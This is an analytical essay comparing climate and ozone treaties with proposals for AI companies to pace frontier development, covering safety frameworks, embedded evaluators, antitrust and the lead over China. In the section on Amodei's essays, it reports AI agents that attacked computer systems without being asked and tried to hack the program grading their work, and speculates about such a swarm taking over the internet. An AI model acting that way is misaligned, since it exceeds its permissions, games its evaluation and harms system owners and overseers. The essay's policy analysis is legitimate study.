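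The countries that stayed bound by their Kyoto targets through 2012 met them, some by buying emissions credits. Their compliance is a poor guide to the treaty's effect, because the recession that began in 2008 reduced emissions in most rich countries, and emissions in Russia and much of eastern Europe had already fallen with the economic collapse of the early 1990s.

The redundancy objection partly applies to the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol presupposed that governments could punish a large member for leaving, and governments with that power could have agreed on a better treaty that made deeper cuts and brought in the biggest developing countries. But they would still have needed emission limits, a way to divide them among countries and a way to check compliance.

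### Paris

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires much less cooperation. Each government chooses its own pledge, reports on its progress and is expected to make a stronger pledge every five years. Nobody can penalise a government that misses its pledge. The common goal is to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Almost every country has joined.

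Barrett and Dannenberg tested the Paris Agreement's design in a laboratory game shortly before governments signed it, as Inside Climate News describes in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Players held poker chips that stood for emissions cuts and could put some of them into a common pot. If the pot reached a threshold, the group avoided a "catastrophe" and everyone received a large payment. If it fell short, each player got only a little. The players knew the threshold's range but not its exact value. They agreed on a goal for the pot, and then each announced a pledge.

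Some groups also reviewed one another's pledges, as governments do under the Paris Agreement. The reviews led players to set a higher collective goal and promise more, but they contributed fewer chips than they had promised, and barely more than players in groups without reviews. Barrett's explanation was that players wanted assurance that others would contribute, which a review does not provide. Players who contribute generously lose their chips without any benefit if the pot still falls short.

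The game isolates one mechanism, and governments differ from its players. They have voters, industries and courts at home, and over ten years the price of clean energy can change what they want to do. Jessica Green, a political scientist quoted by Inside Climate News, thinks the lobbying power of fossil fuel companies matters more than free-riding. If she is right, better assurances between governments would not help much. Nathaniel Keohane, who heads an American climate think tank, said in the same article that the agreement was beginning to work as intended. Barrett wanted to keep it and add smaller agreements for particular industries, with trade restrictions like those in the ozone treaty.

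Governments have promised too little to keep warming below 2°C, and many are not on course to deliver even that. The UN Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments carried out all their pledges, and by 2.8°C under the policies then in force. If every pledge were met, emissions in 2035 would be about 15 per cent below their 2019 level. Keeping warming below 2°C would require a cut of 35 per cent, and limiting it to 1.5°C would require 55 per cent.

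The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The first withdrawal took effect in November 2020 and lasted 107 days, until the country rejoined under President Joe Biden. President Donald Trump ordered the second on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. That month he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention. Only members of that convention can join the Paris Agreement. The UN Environment Programme expected the American departure from Paris to add about 0.1°C to warming. The agreement can survive the loss of the second-largest emitter because each country's cuts help regardless of what the others do, and because members had committed to so little that few were tempted to follow.

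The agreement's effect is much harder to measure. Around the time governments adopted it, projections of warming this century under existing policies were about 3 to 3.5°C, and they have since fallen. But solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have also become far cheaper, and governments would have bought many of them without any treaty. Isaksen's method cannot separate the effect of the agreement from that of cheaper technology, because almost no countries remain outside the agreement from which to build a twin.

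### Two hundred evaluations

Similar evaluations to those of the Helsinki Protocol exist for treaties on other subjects. A team led by Steven Hoffman reviewed them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the work took ten years and that the team found 224 quantitative evaluations among 24,096 records. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine statistically, and the team analysed 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?* in Nautilus.

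Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable effect on average. Some appeared to do harm. The worst case was the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

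Outside trade and finance, enforcement powers, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design feature associated with better results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association. This is roughly what Downs and colleagues would have predicted. Trade treaties, however, did equally well with or without formal enforcement, as Poirier told Nautilus. This is probably because trading partners can punish a cheat by raising their own tariffs, even if the treaty has no enforcement clause. A country harmed by carbon dioxide has no such remedy, since it can't withhold a stable climate from one polluter.

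The team also found larger effects when researchers measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Isaksen found the same pattern for sulphur. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiations influence governments, through publicity and contact between officials, more than the law does later. The pattern could equally mean that governments tend to sign when they are already changing course.

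To average results from very different studies, the team converted each one into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. If a treaty is estimated to have cut pollution by 20 per cent, with a standard error of 12 points, its Z-statistic is 1.7, short of the usual threshold of about 2. If another treaty is estimated to have raised trade by 2 per cent, with a standard error of half a point, its Z-statistic is 4. The pollution treaty may have achieved far more, but it gets a lower score because a few dozen national emissions records contain less information than thousands of trade flows between pairs of countries. A finding of no measurable effect therefore partly reflects how little data there is.

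The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the INF Treaty and the other agreements between Washington and Moscow. The finding on enforcement also has a selection problem. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case adding penalties to other treaties would achieve less than the figures suggest.

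### What carries over to AI

The main lesson of the pollution record for AI is to measure a promise against what would have happened without it. Suppose frontier AI companies have been quadrupling the compute in their largest training runs every year and now promise only to triple it. If they would otherwise have kept quadrupling it, the promise slows growth substantially, even though growth remains rapid. The Sofia freeze was similarly useful although it cut nothing. If a shortage of chips or electricity would have held the companies to tripling anyway, the promise changes nothing, and every company will keep it. To know which is true, an outsider would need evidence of what the companies planned before the talks began, such as chip orders, building contracts and budgets.

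The findings on enforcement apply less directly to AI. An agreement that relied only on companies or governments publishing reports about themselves would resemble the Paris Agreement, and the laboratory game and the review of treaties give little reason to expect such reports to change behaviour. But information matters more when the parties can act on it. Norway could not usefully have responded to British sulphur emissions by increasing its own, but if one of two AI rivals learns that the other has secretly resumed a large training run, it can resume its own, and the fear of that response may deter cheating.

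Nobody could evaluate an AI agreement the way Isaksen evaluated the sulphur protocol. By her reckoning, a single country's result can pass the standard test of significance only if there are at least 41 unaffected countries to compare it with. Far fewer companies or countries build the most advanced AI systems, and an agreement among some of them would affect all the others, who might hurry to catch up or slow down because they had no leaders to copy. Pollution can also be measured every year, whereas a catastrophe may never occur. If an agreement reduced the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 5, there would most likely be no catastrophe with or without it, so the record would not show whether it had worked.

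A treaty's effect can also take decades to establish. Researchers were still disputing the effect of the Helsinki Protocol 35 years after governments signed it. Anyone judging an AI agreement within a year or two would have to rely on cruder evidence, such as whether the parties cancelled something they had already begun to build, as the United States did with battleships in 1922.

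## The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best claim of any environmental treaty to have changed what governments did. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam and for cleaning electronics. CFCs rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Every country has joined the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves it, reported in November 2026 that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances were no longer in use. Yet economists have made a serious case that the original agreement was redundant.

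### What governments agreed

The first agreement was a compromise between American negotiators, who had proposed cuts of up to 95 per cent, and the European Community, which wanted little more than a cap. It froze consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then required it to fall 20 per cent below that level from 1993 and 50 per cent below it from 1998. Poorer countries that used very little could wait ten years. A government calculates its consumption by adding imports to production and subtracting exports, so it can do this with records from a few chemical plants and its customs service, without foreign inspectors.

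The treaty also restricted trade with non-members. Members stopped importing CFCs from them in 1990, later stopped exporting to them, and extended the import ban to goods that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would therefore lose its foreign suppliers and many of its foreign customers. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven governments, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, which they had done by January 1989.

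In London in June 1990, members set up the Multilateral Fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of giving up CFCs. Donors promised up to $240 million for the first three years, but a third of that depended on more countries joining, above all China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Finally, an adjustment clause lets members tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that meets certain further conditions can decide. The new limit binds every member about six months later without fresh ratification. Under the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, no country could receive a new target without its consent. Members of the ozone treaty used the clause almost at once, agreeing in 1990 that rich countries would end CFC consumption by 2000 and in 1992 moving the deadline up to 1996. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment,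 which each government must ratify for itself. By 2024 members had adopted 14 adjustments and five amendments.

### The case that the treaty was unnecessary

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the 50 per cent cut would cost Americans $21 billion in 1985 dollars. The benefit to them would be $1,373 billion if the United States made the cut alone, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer, and $3,575 billion if the other members cut too. These figures depend heavily on how the agency valued lives saved in the distant future, but the United States would have gained by acting alone even if the agency had overstated the benefit sixtyfold. In Barrett's simple model, the United States needed no treaty to act, because its own benefit from acting exceeded the cost.

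Other governments seem to have been in a similar position. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler studied the cuts that 61 countries made between 1986 and 1989. The treaty required no cuts until 1993. Richer and politically freer countries had cut more. Murdoch and Sandler expected this of governments pursuing their own interests, and concluded that the Montreal Protocol had mainly codified voluntary reductions.

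DuPont, an American company, was the largest producer of CFCs, making about a quarter of the world's supply, and had fought regulation for years. In 1986 it accepted the idea of an international limit, and in March 1988, after a panel of scientists confirmed that CFCs were depleting ozone, it announced that it would stop making them. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. The replacements would sell for more, and few rivals knew how to make them. A worldwide limit therefore suited DuPont much better than American rules that left foreign producers free to sell CFCs.

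A critic can conclude that the country most able to block the treaty wanted the cuts anyway, and that its leading producer expected to profit from them. However, the evidence on the early cuts is weaker than it looks, because companies may have been preparing for a treaty they expected. Isaksen had the same problem with sulphur emissions, which began to fall before governments signed a treaty.

Even if the critic is right about the 1980s, the 50 per cent cut was too small to solve the problem. In *Nature* in 1996, Slaper and colleagues projected that skin cancer rates in the United States and north-western Europe would quadruple by 2100 with no limits, double under the 1987 terms, and peak at about 10 per cent above the normal level under the 1992 terms. Most of the protection came from agreements made after the voluntary cuts.

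Some of the deeper cuts might have happened without a treaty too. In March 1989 the European Community's ministers agreed to end CFC use by the end of the century, and President George H. W. Bush said the United States would do the same. The best-known estimate of the treaty's value, a 2009 simulation by Newman and colleagues, does not account for this. It assumed that production of these chemicals would grow by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. That assumption is fair for a world without limits, but it is a poor guess at what governments would have done without this particular agreement.

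It is easiest to argue that the treaty made a difference in the countries that had the least reason to act alone. China and India used few CFCs in 1987, but hundreds of millions of their people had no refrigerator and would soon be able to afford one. CFC output in poorer countries was still growing in the early 1990s. It had nearly ended by 2010, on the treaty's timetable, and the Multilateral Fund paid most of the cost. Nobody has shown that these governments would have paid for the change themselves.

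### Trade ban or cheap substitutes?

Countries may have joined the ozone treaty because its trade ban made staying outside too costly, or because replacements for CFCs turned out to be so cheap that joining cost them little.

The earlier model of 100 countries helps to separate them. Suppose substitutes cut the cost of acting from 9.5 to 3, while each country's action is still worth 1 to every country. With no trade ban, three members can now break even, so the stable treaty shrinks from ten countries to three. Acting still costs each country 2 more than it gains from its own effort, so free-riding continues. Substitutes alone produce universal action only if they cut the cost below 1, and then no treaty is needed.

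With a trade ban, the saving from substitutes matters a great deal. Once 60 other countries have joined, a ban persuades the next one to join if each lost trading partner costs it more than about 0.4. After substitutes reduce the cost of acting, a loss of 0.1 per partner is enough. The ban still fails if too few countries have joined. The treaty avoided this problem by taking effect only once countries with two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so no government risked joining a small club.

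Outsiders also had to believe the threat of a trade ban, and Barrett argued that leakage made it credible. If members had kept trading with outsiders, factories outside the treaty would have expanded to supply the customers that members' factories were giving up. He added that a sanction that works need never be imposed. Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, and never had to. The ban on trade with outsiders probably broke world trade rules against discrimination, but no government had complained by 1999, when he wrote.

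Taiwan offers the clearest evidence of the trade ban's effect, because it faced the threat of the ban and complied without receiving payments. The UN does not recognise it as a state, so it could not join the treaty or draw on the Multilateral Fund. But the treaty exempts outsiders from the ban if they show that they follow its rules, and Taiwan, a large exporter of electronics, ended CFC consumption in 1996, on the rich countries' schedule.

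The falling cost of replacing CFCs helps to explain why governments moved so quickly from a 50 per cent cut to a complete phase-out. The American government first estimated that the cut would cost $3.55 for each kilogram of CFC avoided, but by 1993 it expected a phase-out to cost $2.45. Some electronics companies found that they could save money by cleaning circuit boards with water or by not cleaning them at all.

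However, the treaty was partly responsible for the substitutes. DuPont had largely shelved its research on them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty seemed likely. No company would build a plant to make a more expensive replacement while customers could still buy CFCs. The prospect of limits created a market for substitutes, and their falling costs then made deeper limits acceptable.

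Barrett thought that the Multilateral Fund changed the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere. The fund also made the ban fairer, since threatening a poor country that has little to gain from protecting the ozone layer looks like bullying unless someone covers its costs. When Russia warned that it could not meet the 1996 deadline, treaty members hinted that they would restrict its trade, which Barrett thought worked. Foreign donors also paid to close Russia's factories, which stopped making CFCs in 2000.

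Funding is still the difficult part. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reported that members agreed on $695 million at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, of which only $360 million was new money.

### Catching a cheat

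By 2010 every country had promised to stop making CFCs, and official reports showed almost no production. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, used mainly in making foam, had been about a quarter higher in 2014 to 2016 than in the decade to 2012. The gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily account for the difference, which indicated that somebody was making CFC-11 again.

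Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, named Chinese foam factories that admitted to using CFC-11. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, which was releasing about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013. The Chinese government inspected factories and destroyed illegal stocks, and by 2019 both Chinese and global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier levels.

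No member imposed trade penalties, so exposure and Chinese enforcement seem to have been enough. China had an interest in ending the trade, which undercut the legal foam makers it regulated, so the episode is weak evidence of how the treaty would work against a government determined to cheat. The system also took about five years to detect the illegal emissions, and scientists never located the source of the other half of the emissions because the network had no stations near enough to many of the possible sources.

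The same weakness affects HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product of making another refrigerant. The Scientific Assessment Panel's *SAP Report on HFC 23* estimates emissions from atmospheric measurements, and its estimates do not match what governments report. At Kigali, members encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked for more analysis, but could not agree on the terms for new monitoring stations in the global South. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the world is losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. The scientists who detected the CFC-11 violations depended on stations that the treaty neither owns nor pays for, and governments can close them for reasons unrelated to ozone.

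### The state of the ozone layer

Scientists publish a full assessment every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if governments keep their current policies. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* adds that ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 back to earlier levels. The full 2026 report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

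The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole was among the smallest in over two decades. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds. Trends over many years are more reliable. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* reports a statistically significant recovery in the upper stratosphere between 2000 and 2014. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* reports that ozone through the whole depth of the atmosphere, outside the polar regions, was still 2 per cent below its 1964–1980 average in 2017 to 2020.

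An exemption in the treaty could delay recovery beyond the dates projected in 2022. The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators believed that only 0.5 per cent of the material escaped and that its use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April 2026 study that found that this use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. At current rates, the emissions could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. Members could end the exemption, but they would be regulating an industry that has grown up around it.

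### How a weak agreement led to a strong one

The redundancy objection assumes that the capacity to coordinate is fixed, but in the ozone case it grew between one agreement and the next. In 1987 a critic could have said, with rough accuracy, that a complete phase-out was impossible and a 50 per cent cut unnecessary. Five years later governments had agreed on the phase-out.

Some of the growth had nothing to do with the treaty. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but its cause was still in dispute in 1987. The evidence that settled the matter arrived six months after governments signed the treaty, and it would have alarmed them even without it.

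The treaty's design helped governments act on the news. Expert panels, which included engineers from companies that used CFCs, reported regularly on which replacements worked. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the panels much of the credit for the speed of the later cuts. DuPont and its competitors had invested in substitutes and now wanted governments to retire CFCs faster. Each new member made the trade ban more costly for countries still outside the treaty. The adjustment clause spared governments a second round of ratification, in which any parliament could have stalled.

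The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty is better evidence that the institution itself mattered, because no new threat to ozone prompted it. Many companies had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but warm the climate, so members agreed to reduce HFCs as well. Scientists expect this to avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The Kyoto Protocol had covered the same gases in rich countries, but their use kept growing. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first targets under the amendment and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

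The Kigali Amendment also has a trade ban, but it does not start until 2033. By July 2026 all but 25 members had ratified, according to the Ozone Secretariat, so about 173 joined before any penalty applied. Some may have ratified because they expected the ban. Others had money from the fund, working substitutes and officials who had spent decades running the same licensing system for other gases. So a trade ban may matter most when a treaty has no record yet and its members have little reason to trust it.

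Negotiators on AI could easily copy the adjustment clause. The trade ban would be harder to copy because members must control something that outsiders need. The nearest counterpart is limits on exports of advanced chips. The ozone timetable would be harder still to copy. More than eight years passed between the signing of the treaty and the end of CFC consumption in rich countries, and the damage done in the meantime was gradual and reversible. Starting with a weak agreement makes sense if harm builds up slowly enough for stronger agreements to follow in time. If a dangerous AI capability could arrive within two or three years, the first version of a treaty might be the only one with time to take effect.

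## Voluntary restraint by AI companies

An AI company can restrain itself without waiting for a treaty. Since 2023 the largest developers have published safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will put in place before it trains or releases a model that has them. A company might promise that if its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company will block requests for such help and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

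The companies write, interpret and amend these frameworks themselves, and several make their own conduct depend on their rivals'. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with two sets of measures, one that it would adopt regardless of what its rivals did and a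 stricter one that it recommended to the whole industry.

Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does make sense for some dangers. A terrorist will use whichever model refuses least, so once one company sells an unguarded model, another company's refusals protect few people. The clauses make less sense for the danger that a company loses control of its own system, because each developer adds to that risk. Suppose a careless company has a 5 per cent chance of losing control and a careful one has a 2 per cent chance. The chance of at least one disaster is about 7 per cent. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to match its rival's, the chance rises to nearly 10 per cent.

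Anthropic made the opposite kind of conditional promise in June 2026, in an essay on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company expected to slow or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and this could be verified. If every company made this promise, they could all keep it either by slowing together or by continuing to race. As in the assurance game, slowing would require one company to move first or all of them to move at an agreed moment.

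### From the July letter to the November delay

In July, AI company employees asked Washington for tools to slow AI development in *Pacing the Frontier*. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Two developments had changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had also attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worried that within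 six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

In the first of the three steps in Amodei's plan, evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

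According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the leaders of three rival companies endorsed the essay the day it came out. Amodei published it at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, agreed at 7 p.m. but added that the details needed work.

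On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord asks each company that trains frontier models for four layers of control: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses both, and a board committee oversees everyone. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no legal force, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance. Trump called it "morally binding", Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Amodei called it only "a start".

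In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, moved from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) gives the main reasons as protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

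### Sacks's dare and Grace's question

Critics had been making the redundancy objection for months. When the employees' letter appeared in July, the newsletter The AI Daily Brief reported the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could in theory stop on its own. Late on 12 September, David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote, "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's shaping of the rules for its own benefit.

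Sacks's test assumes that a company that sincerely wants a slowdown would slow down alone, which is false in a prisoner's dilemma because the company would only lose customers to a less careful rival. His test is fairer for steps that put a company at little disadvantage, such as admitting evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to do without waiting for a law. Altman also agreed with Sacks that OpenAI did not need legislation or an exemption from competition law before it worked on safety.

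Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all said that AI endangered humanity, and all went on building it. In April, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked in *An easy coordination problem?* whether anyone really thought that, if the four decided together to pause, they would fail to win over the other people they needed or to work out how to police the agreement (Grace 2026). She noted that one of the four had been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. She included China's leader among the people they would need to win over, and doubted that he was beyond persuasion.

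Sacks thought the companies did not need the government. Grace thought they could coordinate more than they admitted but were not doing so. Five months later the four took nine hours to agree publicly that AI should slow down, which supports her view. But only an accord about internal controls and some promises by individual companies followed. Eleven weeks after his first essay, Amodei was still asking for a law to limit the pace.

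### Antitrust law

One explanation is that an agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, typically including agreements between competitors to limit output. In a joint pause, competing AI companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

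Even a court that weighed the benefits might refuse to count safety among them. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies that lose such cases pay three times the damages they caused. White House approval would not fully protect them, because state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

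The legal risk to companies depends on how the pause is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it and notifies the others, who then stop work on similar models. Felstead sees little legal danger if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal contract among the companies carries the most risk, and separate contracts between each company and the same auditor fall somewhere in between. The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause work are also the evidence that a prosecutor would need.

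Antitrust law does not forbid a company to slow down alone, so it does not answer Sacks. It is a better answer to Grace, because if the four leaders called one another to decide when to stop training, the calls could become evidence of a conspiracy. Legislators can remove this obstacle without requiring the companies to trust one another more. Congress could require developers to stop at specified levels of capability, and companies obeying that law would not be conspiring. As a lesser step, Felstead suggested in an earlier Lawfare article that Congress could protect safety work as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. He had explored such changes at greater length in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

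Other critics distrust the request itself. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's wish for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic Armageddon*, had already accused Amodei of raising fears that also hurt his competitors. Karpf thought Amodei's concern might be genuine but asked whether the industry should police itself, given that Anthropic was preparing to go public and telling investors about a $30 trillion market.

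They have an economic point, because a joint slowdown would let companies keep selling their existing models while spending less on new ones. Competition law treats limits on output harshly for this reason. But an agreement can still be worthwhile when its sponsor is self-interested. DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly because it expected to profit from the substitutes, and the ozone treaty still worked. A more useful test is which companies the proposed rules would disadvantage. Amodei wants a law that would stop companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. This would hold back the leading company most, and its rivals could use the time to catch up. Permission to set the pace in private meetings would be far easier to abuse, and even Felstead wants only a narrow exemption with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

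### Hidden cheating, hold-outs and investors

Companies would also need to know that their rivals were keeping the agreement. Outsiders cannot see a company's research until it releases a product, so a company could cheat in secret for months. The companies' main answer is embedded evaluators. These also ease a version of the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where inspectors learn too much, because evaluators see a company's secrets but need to share only their verdict with its rivals. If evaluators catch a company cheating after six weeks, it has gained only about six weeks of extra work.

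Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but so far they check only the company's own promises. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave, and it would be most tempted to do so when they had found something serious. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project shortly after the July letter, argued that such auditors would be enough to enforce American rules if the government backed them.

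Companies that refuse to slow down limit how long a slowdown can last. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that stops alone delays the frontier by a few months at most. If the four companies whose leaders endorsed pacing all stopped, the delay could last no longer than their lead over the fifth company or the best Chinese developer, whichever was closer.

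Investors might punish a company that slows down. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning that its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Yet Anthropic announced its training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, so shareholder pressure did not prevent a delay of that size. Shareholders might object more to a long pause by one company than to a joint slowdown, which could leave every company's profits higher.

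The profit motive is also a reason to doubt the second premise of the redundancy objection. Even if the four companies could legally cooperate and check one another perfectly, each would still earn more by being ahead. The better alternative is a law that binds every American developer, but the companies can't pass one, however well they cooperate.

### The lead over China

Amodei accepts that the same limit applies between countries. He wrote that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them and endanger national security. Sacks and other technology investors made a similar argument against any slowdown.

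The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that if American companies halted, Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up, because much of their progress comes from copying. They use American algorithms and train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which no American lead could provide. They disagree mainly about how soon researchers will learn to control systems more capable than themselves. American restraint might be enough if researchers learn this within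 a year, but if it takes ten, restraint helps mainly by preparing for an agreement with China.

Amodei's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, is therefore the most important for anyone who shares Lifland's view. The Internet Governance Project (2026) objected that pacing would require cooperation with China, to which Anthropic wants to deny advanced chips. The two policies are consistent in the short run, since restricting chips protects the lead that makes a slowdown possible. But they could conflict later if Beijing takes the restrictions as a reason to refuse an agreement. So far the American and Chinese governments have got no further than a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a promise of more talks.

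### What the six weeks were worth

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". If Anthropic is three months ahead of the next American company, six weeks is nearly half its lead. But Lifland's median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although he thought this estimate was slightly too low.

The figures differ so much because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping its research. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI improves as companies train with more compute and find better algorithms. The algorithms come from human researchers, experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that do research, so better AI speeds up the search for still better AI. The forecasters run the model many times with different assumptions, and the median is the middle result. A late training run delays one improved AI model for research by a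 few weeks while almost everything else continues. If Anthropic's research goes 6 per cent slower without the new model, it loses about two and a half days of progress over 42 days. It can also start training in January with six more weeks of improvements to its methods.

On this account, the delay also hurt Anthropic less than Amodei implied. Its next product will probably arrive late, and some customers may go elsewhere, but it loses little ground in the race to automate research. The benefit could be even smaller, because Anthropic's delay does not postpone the dangerous capabilities if a rival reaches them first.

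The 14-day wait is shorter but could matter more, because it recurs with every new model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking over AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Lifland estimates that the 60- to 90-day wait Amodei wants in law would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He called his assumptions for the longer wait generous, since he applied it to every small improvement in a model from January 2027.

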